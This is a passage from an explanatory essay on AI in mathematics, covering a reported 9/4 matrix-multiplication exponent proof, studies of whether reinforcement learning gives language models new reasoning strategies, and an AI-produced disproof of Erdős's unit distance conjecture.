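AlphaEvolve is more impressive for its range. DeepMind tried it on more than 50 open problems in analysis, combinatorics, number theory and geometry, and reported that it matched the best known answer in about 75 per cent of cases and improved on it in about 20 per cent. Someone still had to write a scoring program for each problem, and the results depended heavily on that program. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a case in which the researchers asked for a construction that would work for every n but scored it only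 when n was a perfect square. AlphaEvolve found the best answer for all the perfect squares, sometimes by chance and without identifying the principle behind it. For other values of n, its construction was only sometimes the best.

### From 2.371 to 2.25 in October 2026

OpenAI's models worked on the exponent itself. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company's collection of AI-written mathematics contained a bound of 2.258 in late September and one of 9/4, or 2.25, in early October. The October bound is about 0.12 below the old record, while all the earlier work since 1990 had lowered the bound by less than 0.005.

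The October proof starts from polynomials, because their products can be computed with few multiplications. Multiplying a polynomial with *a* coefficients by one with *b* coefficients takes *ab* multiplications by the schoolbook method, but only *a* + *b* − 1 by interpolation. Interpolation evaluates both polynomials at *a* + *b* − 1 values of *z*, multiplies each pair of results, and works out the coefficients of the product from them. The other steps only add numbers or scale them by fixed amounts, which doesn't count towards the total.

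The proof's central trick gets three small products out of one larger one. In its simplest case, with ε standing for a very small number, the multiplication is

(a₀ + a₁z) × (p + εq₀z + εq₁z² + rz³)

The five coefficients of the product are

a₀p,  a₁p + εa₀q₀,  ε(a₁q₀ + a₀q₁),  a₀r + εa₁q₁,  a₁r

As ε shrinks to 0, the first two become a₀p and a₁p, and the last two become a₀r and a₁r. Dividing the middle one by ε gives a₁q₀ + a₀q₁. Computing these results separately would take six multiplications, but interpolation needs only 2 + 4 − 1 = 5. All five results are small matrix products: the middle one multiplies a row by a column, and the other four multiply a column by a number. A standard technique from around 1980 removes ε at the end without affecting the exponent.

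Pass extends the trick so that c polynomial multiplications do the work of c + 2. The polynomials become slightly longer, which uses up part of the gain. Repeating the construction in many variables gives any exponent above

(3/2) · log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

With c = 10 this is about 2.367, below the old record. With c = 100 it is about 2.261, and as c grows it approaches 9/4. Pass calls the resulting algorithm "galactic" because its hidden constants are enormous, so it won't speed up matrix multiplication on any real computer.

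OpenAI's proof showed that faster methods exist without constructing one. Others built on it within a month. Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, and Pass both gave explicit algorithms. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, extended the bound from the complex numbers to every field, meaning any number system with the usual addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (2026) then simplified the argument, reaching the same result without some of the most advanced theory.

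Amanov and colleagues say that the proof uses new ideas. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), which sorts the contents of OpenAI's October release into new and old, lists as new an inequality for combining computations that share an input and a way of tracking how the amount of computation grows for polynomial multiplication. Strassen's 1980s theory for comparing such computations and the technique for removing ε were already known. The model therefore used new steps to connect tools that specialists had known for decades. Earlier work had mostly refined a different approach, but Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall proved in 2015 that even a broad version of it could not get below about 2.31, so reaching 9/4 required another starting point.

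### The lower bound in November

Amanov and colleagues also proved that no combination of the October proof's ingredients could give an exponent below 9/4, but this left open whether a different method could. On 24 November, OpenAI released a 111-page paper proving that no method can, so the exponent is exactly 9/4.

Earlier lower bounds were very weak. Maier mentions one of about 2.5n² multiplications, which doesn't rule out an exponent of 2. The new proof works by contradiction. It shows that a method with an exponent below 9/4 could repeatedly shrink networks that test whether all the words in a list are different, while a separate argument shows that these networks can't shrink below a certain size.

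The new bound is much less informative for matrices of any particular size. The paper gives a minimum of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, which is only 12 for 4×4 matrices, so the search for a scheme with fewer than 48 is still open.

OpenAI wrote the main theorem and its proof in Lean. The Lean version allows addition, subtraction and multiplication but not division, which Maier considers a small difference for the exponent because Strassen showed in 1973 how to remove divisions. The Lean proof does not cover the minimum for each size of matrix. In December, Go Check Yourself rebuilt the proof's roughly 258,000 lines from source for *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026). Two separate checking programs accepted the proof, and the audit found no missing steps or added assumptions.

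People have had more trouble understanding the November proof than the October one. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University calling the paper "poorly written, long and obfuscated". While reading it, Zamir and Ryan Williams of MIT noticed an important result that the paper had not pointed out: a circuit of simple logic gates that tests whether all the items in a list are different has to grow faster than the list. Previous bounds for problems of this kind were only proportional to the length of the list. The Go Check Yourself audit has since supplied, in Lean, the step that carries the paper's bound over to ordinary circuits.

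Zamir concluded that people are still needed to decide which results matter. The episode only partly supports this. The paper doesn't mention the result, which shows that neither the model nor OpenAI drew attention to it, but nobody seems to have asked the model what else its proof implied.

### Which part was the surprise

The belief that the exponent would turn out to be 2 is well documented. Chris Umans of the California Institute of Technology told Quanta Magazine (2021), "I want the exponent to be two because it's beautiful," and added that scientific thinking about the question was hard to tell apart from wishful thinking. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) recalls colleagues who were extremely confident of 2, though he saw no strong argument either way.

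The October result was consistent with that belief. Anyone who expected 2 also expected the record to keep falling, and could take 9/4 as a large step toward 2, even if the size of the step and the route were surprising. The November result showed that the record could not fall below 9/4, so the experts who had expected 2 were wrong.

Aaronson was even more surprised that a proof was possible. He had never expected proving any lower bound above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. On this account, the November result is a much clearer AlphaZero moment than AlphaTensor's or AlphaEvolve's schemes, because it contradicted experts' opinions on record, Lean confirmed it, and no human proof existed to copy.

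AlphaTensor could not have produced this result, because its game can prove that a scheme exists but failing to find a better one, however many times it plays, doesn't rule one out. The same is true of AlphaEvolve when its score is the number of multiplications. Proving a lower bound requires an argument about every possible method, which OpenAI's model could write because it worked in the general language of proofs. Its companion results in other fields that autumn also suggest that its ability was not limited to matrices. But mathematics has unusually reliable ways to check answers, so we can't infer from this success how the model would do where answers are hard to check.

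### Sorting, video and chips

DeepMind and Google have used similar methods on engineering problems, usually with smaller gains. AlphaDev (2023) treated writing a sorting routine as a game in which each move adds one processor instruction. Its routine for three items used 17 instructions instead of 18, and its routine for five items used 42 instead of 46. DeepMind reported that the routines made sorting up to 70 per cent faster for short lists but only about 1.7 per cent faster for lists of more than 250,000 items. The maintainers of a standard C++ library adopted them.

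DeepMind used MuZero to decide how strongly to compress each frame of a video. Early choices affect how much data is left for later frames, so looking ahead helps. In tests on a wide range of videos, MuZero reduced the amount of data by about 4 per cent on average at similar quality. A saving that size is valuable to YouTube, but it doesn't require any idea that video engineers would have rejected.

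Google's AlphaChip places the large components of a computer chip one at a time and earns a higher score for shorter wires and less congestion. Unlike AlphaGo, it does not search ahead. Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2021 that, in under six hours, AlphaChip produced layouts that matched or beat those of human experts. Google has since used it on several generations of its own AI chips.

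Other researchers have disputed the comparison. In 2023 Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method as closely as it could and found that it generally did worse than commercial software and often worse than simulated annealing, a much older technique that makes random changes and keeps mostly the good ones. Google's team replied that the group had not trained the system on other chips first and had used far less computing power. *Nature* reviewed Google's paper and let it stand, with an addendum.

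Google's continued use of AlphaChip is good evidence that the layouts work, but not that they are better than what other tools would have produced. To settle that, someone would have to run the full method and competing methods on the same modern chips with equal effort, but the designs of Google's chips are secret. By contrast, a 48-multiplication scheme fits on a few pages, and anyone with algebra software can check it.

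## Whether reinforcement learning gives language models new strategies

AlphaGo Zero's new ideas had to come from trial and error, but a language model has already learned from human writing, so it is harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds. In a post in early 2025, Andrej Karpathy used "Move 37" to name the moment when trial and error leads an AI to a new move that is "secretly brilliant even to expert humans". He wrote that imitating experts can't produce such moves. Many researchers hoped that trial and error would take language models beyond their human examples, as it had with Go programs.

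### What DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was an early test of whether reinforcement learning could give language models new strategies. Developers often train a base model on worked solutions before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped that stage because human examples might keep a model from finding better ways of reasoning that people don't use, according to its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

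At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions in mathematics, programming or logic. A verifier compared the final answer with the known one or ran the code. Each answer then got a score, called its advantage, for how well it did relative to the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and four of the 16 are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes every token (a word or part of a word) in the right answers more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely. If only one answer is right, its advantage is +3.9, so a rare right answer has a large effect. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

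Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard American competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, well above the average human competitor. Its answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. In an "aha moment" highlighted in the paper, the model interrupts a calculation with "Wait, wait" and goes back over the derivation.

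The model's skill improved a lot, but this was not an AlphaZero moment, because checking a calculation is a familiar strategy. Maths teachers recommend it, and a base model's training data contains many examples of people doing it. Researchers call it "discovery" if reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, and "sharpening" if it only makes the model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. Accuracy on single attempts can rise in either case, so it isn't enough to show which one happened.

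### Giving the base model more attempts

Sampling many answers from the base model can help. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A solution with a probability of 0.001 per attempt has about a 63 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 attempts. The pass@k score is the chance of solving a problem at least once in k attempts, averaged over all problems in a test. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) notes that pass@1 and pass@k at a high k can move in opposite directions. In an invented example, a base model solves each of two problems 5 per cent of the time. Training raises its success rate to 90 per cent on one and lowers it to zero on the other. Pass@1 rises from 5 to 45 per cent, but pass@256 falls from almost 100 per cent to 50 per cent.

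Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this measure in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. Most were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The tests covered mathematics, programming and questions about images, with k as high as 1,024 on the AIME. The trained models were ahead at k = 1, in some cases by nearly 30 percentage points. The original models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and maths problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128.

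In a closer study, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

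On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning solved 19 of the 30 problems in at least one attempt. Its base model solved the same 19 and four more. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had improved the models without giving them new ways of reasoning. Their paper was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS 2025.

The evidence that reinforcement learning narrows the range of problems a model can solve is weaker than the evidence that it doesn't widen that range. In the same study, three of the six versions of reinforcement learning scored 0.1 to 0.6 points above the base model at pass@256 on new problems. The claim that trained models only write what the base model would have written is also based partly on a small check, in which the base model gave high probabilities to a trained model's answers on two AIME problems.

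Yue and colleagues suggest that language models might differ from AlphaGo Zero because random text almost never solves a problem, while a Go program can finish a game by playing random legal moves. A language model therefore has to stay close to what it learned from human writing, where it earns most of its rewards. Imitating a stronger model gets around this limit. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions did better than its base model at every k (the number of attempts per problem), so the limit was not due to its size.

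Human knowledge can also hinder new ideas. In *The Value of Not Knowing*, D'Ambrosio, Albalak and colleagues (2026) found that small models with little or no training on a topic proposed ideas about it that scored as more novel and useful than those of ordinary models.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

An AIME answer is always a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. A model with no mathematical ability, guessing at random, would therefore have a 63 per cent chance of answering a problem correctly at least once in 1,000 attempts.

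To check for this risk, Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had solved, leaving out problems that were easy to guess. They found at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a second language model judge many more solutions, several times each. They counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were right. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME up to 1,024 attempts.

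The 2025 problems are the better test because they came out after the base model's training data ended. The advantage was much less clear on two easier sets, since the base model could solve most of the problems properly within a few attempts. There was no improvement on Minerva. The judge was a small model that sometimes gave contradictory verdicts, although Wen and colleagues checked some of its hardest decisions by hand.

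Guessing probably made the base models look better on the AIME than they were. But Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming, where guessing can't explain it because a lucky guess almost never passes a full set of tests.

### Longer training

Another objection was that the models Yue and colleagues tested had trained too briefly and on too few kinds of problem. NVIDIA's ProRL project trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a companion report from NVIDIA, describes a run of about 16,000 GPU-hours on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. A penalty kept the model from drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself, and the researchers periodically replaced that copy with a newer one so learning could continue. Pass@1 rose by 14.7 points in mathematics and 54.8 points on logic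 puzzles. The ProRL team concluded that long training can expand the range of problems a model can solve.

In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), who included four of ProRL's developers, gave ProRL's models and their starting model thousands of attempts per problem, up to 16,384 on some puzzles. The later of two ProRL models solved 48 problems that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model did solve. Both solved another 2,388. When successes are rare, chance alone would lead each model to solve some problems that the other missed, but it would produce about as many gains as losses.

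The effect varies widely between puzzles. On a hard graph-colouring task, an earlier ProRL model was right 96 per cent of the time on the first attempt, against 12 per cent for the starting model, but both reached 100 per cent with 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, the ProRL model scored 28 per cent on the first attempt, against 4 per cent for the starting model, but after 1,024 attempts it trailed with 30 per cent against 40. On three other tasks it stayed ahead even with the most attempts tested, so prolonged training did expand what the model could solve in some cases.

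The starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, which may have left less for reinforcement learning to add. More training of the same kind may not help much. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that gains shrank after thousands of steps and that performance sometimes began to fall.

### Problems the base model never solves

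Reinforcement learning struggles with problems far beyond a model's current ability, because if every attempt fails, the model has no signal about which attempts were better. AlphaZero didn't face this problem because it played against copies of itself, so even its clumsy early games usually had a winner to learn from.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, wrote new puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about building machines that sort robots. They invented a programming language for the solutions so that no model could have seen it before. A 4-billion-parameter model made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles and solved none. Because all 12,800 attempts failed, the model's average chance of success per attempt was almost certainly below 1 in 2,000.

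Rewarding the model only for complete solutions did not work, so Sun and colleagues first rewarded it for the share of test cases its program passed. Its programs improved, but complete solutions were still very rare. They then switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 steps, then rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent.

This is the best evidence for discovery in a language model of this size. The researchers designed the rewards but never showed the model a solution. The new skill had limits, however. In separate experiments on programs that simulate bouncing balls, trained models handled harder cases and new combinations of features they had practised, but did badly when a problem needed a different approach.

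In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a teacher to get past the same difficulty. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems that the model rarely or never solved, gave it the teacher's worked solutions, and then resumed reinforcement learning. This raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. A few examples can therefore make further progress possible, but the new ideas may have come from the teacher.

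### New combinations of old skills

A model might also discover a strategy by combining skills it already has. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds new abilities by making a model better at the individual steps of a task. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, so it completes all ten about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate to 95 per cent per step, the model solves the whole problem about 60 per cent of the time.

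*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* tested this on a small artificial language, so the researchers knew everything the model had seen beforehand. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the earlier version rarely solved, even with far more attempts. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Their models learned to solve it with more numbers than they had practised on, and with arrangements of the calculation not seen in training.

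*OMEGA* (2025) found that models which had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both, and their accuracy was close to zero on problems that needed a new strategy. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* reports that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. But in *Select and Improve* (2026), models learned to link three to five calculations only if they had first seen examples that linked two. Without those examples, the models may have completed a whole chain too rarely to earn any reward.

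The choice of training problems seems to matter a lot. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks improves the separate skills more than training on the separate skills improves performance on the combined tasks.

### A few decisive words

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison so far. It first tests sharpening in the most literal sense, by making the base model's most likely answers even more likely without reinforcement learning. The method raises the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power and rescales the results, so two answers with probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent end up at about 84 and 16. This gave no consistent gain on AIME problems. On an easier test it added about 2 points, compared with 13 from reinforcement learning.

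They then let a base model write the answers but replaced some of its tokens with those of its trained counterpart. They did so only where the two models preferred different tokens, which was about 4 per cent of the time. On 120 AIME problems, the results were:

| How the answer was written | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same opening, then the base model's own favourite token at each disagreement | 14.7% |
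| The trained model's favourite token at each disagreement | 18.4% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% |

The base model evidently had most of the skills it needed, since it wrote 96 per cent of the text in mixed answers that were almost as good as the trained model's. But on its own it did not make the right choices at the decisive points, which the trained model had learned to do from the verifier. The tokens taken from the trained model also affect everything that follows them, and the mixed answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's own.

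Mixing the two models also preserved more variety. With 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5 per cent of the problems, compared with 61.4 per cent for the trained model, which suggests that a model can make better decisions without losing rare solutions.

### Was the strategy already there?

A language model gives every possible next token a probability above zero. As Wu and colleagues point out, this means it gives some probability to every finite text, including proofs nobody has written yet. In this literal sense, every solution is already in the base model, and in an untrained one too. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) notes that, as k grows without limit, pass@k measures only the share of problems a model has any chance of solving. The paper suggests instead measuring how many problems a model solves with at least a given reliability. Yue and colleagues accept that success after an astronomical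 number of attempts would mean nothing. Their argument depends on base models succeeding within about 1,000 attempts, which is a practical number to run.

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct. Move 37 would have about a 63 per cent chance of passing a similar test with 10,000 draws from AlphaGo's imitation network, which gave the move a probability of 1 in 10,000. Those draws would also include thousands of ordinary moves and some terrible ones, and AlphaGo needed its value network and search to pick out Move 37. Pass@k likewise credits the base model with solutions that only the verifier can recognise. A model that finds a proof once in 1,000 attempts is useful mainly to someone with a proof checker, because anyone else would have to read all the attempts.

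Making a rare success reliable is a gain in ability, even if the base model could already find the strategy occasionally. A long solution can be far less likely than any of its steps. If a proof needs ten choices that each have a probability of 1 in 10,000, the base model would write it about once in 10^40 attempts. No practical amount of sampling would find it, and reinforcement learning could reach it only if something rewarded partial progress, as the test cases did in Manufactoria.

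In these experiments, reinforcement learning sometimes took a model beyond what its base model could do. But when a model is rewarded only for a correct final answer, training mostly makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, and it often loses some rare solutions. The evidence comes mainly from models with at most 32 billion parameters, working on competition problems and puzzles, and none of them found a strategy that experts had thought wrong. The language models that produced the mathematical results of 2026 did surprise experts, but outsiders can't tell how much of that ability came from reinforcement learning because they can't sample from the base models.

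## Two conjectures disproved in 2026: unit distances and the Jacobian

In May and July 2026, general-purpose language models produced counterexamples to two well-known conjectures, statements that mathematicians had proposed but never proved. The first, by Paul Erdős, is about distances between points in the plane. The second, the Jacobian conjecture, is about whether certain calculations with polynomials can always be reversed.

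### How often one distance can occur

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. A row of points spaced 1 apart gives n − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, because most points have four nearest neighbours and each pair contains two points.

Erdős found more unit-distance pairs in the grid by choosing a longer distance and then shrinking the grid until that distance became 1. On a grid of whole-number points, a step of 3 across and 4 up has length 5, and so does a step of 5 across. Counting every direction, each point has 12 others at distance 5. It has 16 at distance √65 and 32 at distance √1105, so a large grid contains about 16n pairs that are √1105 apart. Both 65 (5 × 13) and 1,105 (5 × 13 × 17) are products of distinct primes that are one more than a multiple of 4. Each new prime of this kind doubles the number of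 neighbours, but it also makes the distance longer, so the grid has to grow.

The best balance gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant, so the exponent approaches 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement can keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount as n grows. In 1984 Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter proved an upper limit proportional to n^(4/3), which is well above the conjectured limit, so the conjecture could still have been false.

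Hardly anyone thought the unit distance conjecture was false. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives the views of nine mathematicians who studied the AI's solution. One of them, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, had thought about the problem a little and never considered trying to disprove the conjecture. There was also some mathematical evidence for it. OpenAI (2026) noted when it announced the disproof on 20 May that other researchers had shown that the conjecture holds, in a certain sense, for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane.

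On 16 April, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, had put the unit distance problem on a list of the top ten. He wanted to show that many of Erdős's problems were much harder than the ones AI had solved so far. He thought AI would eventually make progress on at least a couple of the ten, but he didn't expect a solution within a month.

### From one number system to an endless series

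The disproof starts from Erdős's grid. Each point (a, b) can be written as the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. When a and b are whole numbers, these are called the Gaussian integers. The distance between two points is the absolute value of their difference, so the task is to find many numbers with an absolute value of exactly 1.

Such numbers come from factorising primes. In the Gaussian integers, 5 is not prime, because it equals (2 + i)(2 − i). The two factors are mirror images with the same absolute value, so dividing the first by the second gives a number with absolute value 1, (3 + 4i)/5. This is the step of 3 across and 4 up after shrinking the grid by a factor of 5. Erdős's method stays in this number system and uses more and more primes.

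OpenAI's model changed the number system instead. A number field extends the ordinary fractions with solutions of polynomial equations, such as √5 or i. Its degree is how many ordinary fractions are needed to specify one of its numbers. The numbers a + bi, where a and b are ordinary fractions, form a field of degree 2. The model used fields of degree 2f, with f growing without limit.

A number in such a field has several versions, because the algebra works equally well with the positive or the negative square root. For example, 1 + √2 has the versions 2.41 and −0.41. In the fields that the proof uses, each number has f complex versions, plus their mirror images. These f versions act as coordinates that place the number in a space of 2f dimensions. In these fields, a number with absolute value 1 in one coordinate also has absolute value 1 in all the others.

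The model kept the set of primes fixed. In a suitable field, a prime such as 101 splits into f pairs of mirror-image factors. Each pair gives the same number of choices, so the number of combinations grows exponentially with f. Some combinations cannot be used because factorisation in these fields is not always unique, and this loss can grow exponentially too. The proof therefore needs an infinite sequence of fields in which the loss per coordinate stays below a fixed limit. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed in the 1960s that such sequences exist.

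The last step turns these numbers into points in the plane. It starts with every number, with a fixed denominator, whose f coordinates all lie within a fixed distance of a chosen centre. Adding any of the numbers of absolute value 1 to a number well inside this window gives another number in the window. The step then keeps only one coordinate of each number, which is a complex number and therefore a point in the plane. No two numbers give the same point, and pairs that differ by a number of absolute value 1 are exactly 1 apart.

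Some invented figures show why this beats the grid. Suppose the window holds n = 100^f numbers, each at distance 1 from 2^f others. Since 2^f is about n^0.15, the number of pairs at distance 1 grows like n^1.15. The exponent stays at 1.15 as f grows because the number of points and the number of neighbours per point both grow exponentially in f.

| | Erdős, 1946 | OpenAI's model, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
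| Number system | Gaussian integers | Fields of ever higher degree |
| Primes | More and more | A fixed set |
| Window | Grows | Stays the same size in each coordinate |
| Exponent | Falls towards 1 | Stays above 1 by a fixed amount |

The real gain is much smaller than in the example. The simplified proof by Alon and colleagues raises the exponent above 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed gain is enough to disprove the conjecture. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then refined the argument to get an exponent of at least 1.014. Even so, n^0.014 doesn't reach 2 until n is about 3 × 10²¹, so nobody could have noticed the effect by drawing points on a computer.

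### What the model did and what people added

OpenAI was testing the model on a collection of Erdős's problems. The company had not trained it specifically for mathematics or set it up to search through proof strategies. The model wrote the proof in one go, and people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to improve the presentation. Outside mathematicians checked the proof, and one of them, Daniel Litt, says he was soon convinced that it was right.

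OpenAI also published an abridged version of the model's reasoning. In it, the model wrote that the best arrangements can always be given coordinates that solve polynomial equations, though the degree of those equations may be enormous. It then wrote that the degree may be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples" and that "Number fields deserve a closer look."

Arul Shankar, a number theorist who read the model's reasoning, reports that the model spent most of it trying to build a counterexample rather than prove the conjecture. It went quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics, then worked methodically on the one that succeeded. Shankar attributes its success to some combination of good intuition, willingness to try long shots and a tendency to attempt constructions. He concludes that current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them through.

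Most of the ingredients were already in the literature. Coding theorists had used infinite sequences of number fields for decades, and Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar trick with primes for a different purpose. The new step was applying these tools to points in the plane while letting the degree grow. People also simplified the argument. The model had used many primes at once and had to balance their number against the waste. Sawin noticed that one prime, raised to a high power, was enough.

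Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, objects that the model's paper didn't properly cite this earlier work. Readers would assume that a human author who left it out had never seen it, but it was probably in the model's training data. This makes the result less independent than AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences, which a program found without any human games. Still, nobody had written a disproof before, so the model can't have copied one.

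### Why specialists had missed it

Bloom lists four conditions that a human solver would have had to meet. Such a person would have needed to

1. spend a lot of time on the problem,
2. try seriously to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős had said again and again that he believed it,
3. think it worthwhile to extend the grid construction to other number fields, and
4. know enough about those fields to see that existing theory could supply the right ones.

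If one mathematician in ten met each condition, and the conditions were independent, only one in 10,000 would meet all four. The true share may be smaller, since people who work on distances in the plane rarely specialise in number fields.

The third condition was harder to meet than it sounds. The improvement appears only if the degree of the field grows while the primes stay fixed, but Sawin explains that the natural first attempt is to pick one larger field and repeat Erdős's argument in it. This gives exactly Erdős's bound, whichever field one picks, so a mathematician who tried this would conclude that the choice of field makes no difference and would have no reason to try a whole series of them.

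Jacob Tsimerman came closer than most to finding a counterexample. He had worked on one briefly, using a changing family of fields whose degree stayed bounded. He also thought of letting the degree increase, but he calls that "a very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and often doesn't work out. He suggests that AI may have an advantage here because it can explore such territory for longer without getting overwhelmed.

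Wood believes that a group with the expertise of the nine would have found the counterexample if it had looked for one for about as long as the nine spent studying the solution. She adds that nobody had any particular reason to assemble such a group. Her estimate is hard to test now that everyone knows the answer, and Tsimerman warns that it's always tempting to call a finished proof obvious.

Litt thinks a well-known question may have a fairly short answer that nobody has found, either because the people working on it share a mistaken belief or because the answer needs ideas from a field they don't know. He thinks mathematics has missed some good results because of this specialisation. A mathematician picks a few questions and tries to understand them deeply, while the best autonomous AI results so far have come from running models through whole lists of problems. That gives far more attention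 to problems that people had stopped thinking about. It also means the successes need to be judged alongside the failures, and Wood points out that this result doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong.

### Gowers's hints

Gowers first heard about the result on a video call and mistakenly thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening wondering whether it might soon be all over for mathematicians. The next morning he learned from an email that the model had disproved it, which was "a big relief".

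Gowers felt relieved because a proof seemed to need a major new idea. Larry Guth and Nets Katz had brought unexpected tools into the subject to solve a closely related problem, about how many different distances there must be among n points, but those tools had not been enough for unit distances. A computer, however, might find a counterexample by trying many things until it got lucky. Gowers says only that he could imagine this, not that it happened.

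To make the comparison more exact, he measures the difficulty of a proof by the hints that an expert would need to reconstruct it. Imagine a book of hints in which common advice has a short code and unusual advice a long one. If the expert needs a hint of k bits (k answers to yes-or-no questions) and then t steps of work, the difficulty is roughly the smallest possible value of

2^k + t

The first term is 2^k because an expert without the hint could try every k-bit code in turn. Suppose a proof would take 5,000 steps with no hint, 1,000 with a 4-bit hint and 100 with a 10-bit hint. The totals are 5,001, 1,016 and 1,124. The 4-bit hint gives the smallest total, so the difficulty is about 1,000. A proof that can't be found without a 40-bit hint has a difficulty of at least a trillion.

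For the unit distance problem, Gowers starts with the hint "Look for a counterexample". Telling someone whether to prove or disprove a conjecture takes only one bit, but a surprising hint conveys more information. An expert who gave the conjecture a 1 in 32 chance of being false would learn five bits from this hint, since 2⁵ is 32.

Gowers's next hint is essentially to generalise the existing construction. Mathematicians often give each other this advice, so its code would be very short. Gowers thinks it would help an expert a great deal. The standard construction is a grid, whose points can naturally be treated as Gaussian integers, and those belong to a larger family of number systems.

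At this stage an expert might still pick one field and get stuck, as Sawin described. When Gowers asked what would have helped, Sawin suggested trying fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. This suggestion is more specific, though part of it is general advice to let a construction change as the problem grows. Sawin thought it would allow substantial progress but probably wouldn't reduce the rest of the proof to an exercise.

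Gowers thinks the full list of hints would be fairly short, and he suspects the list for Guth and Katz's proof would be quite a bit longer. On this view, AI has an advantage in problems with short lists of hints. It knows a huge amount of mathematics, and it can test unlikely statements because wasted time is less of a concern for it than for people.

Nobody has measured these lengths, and Gowers says he is "speculating wildly". The weak point is the third hint, which is surprising and therefore long, though it looks short to someone who has seen the solution. Sawin's calculation had given experts a reason to think that changing the field was useless. Tsimerman had thought of letting the degree grow, but he would have needed a further hint to keep going.

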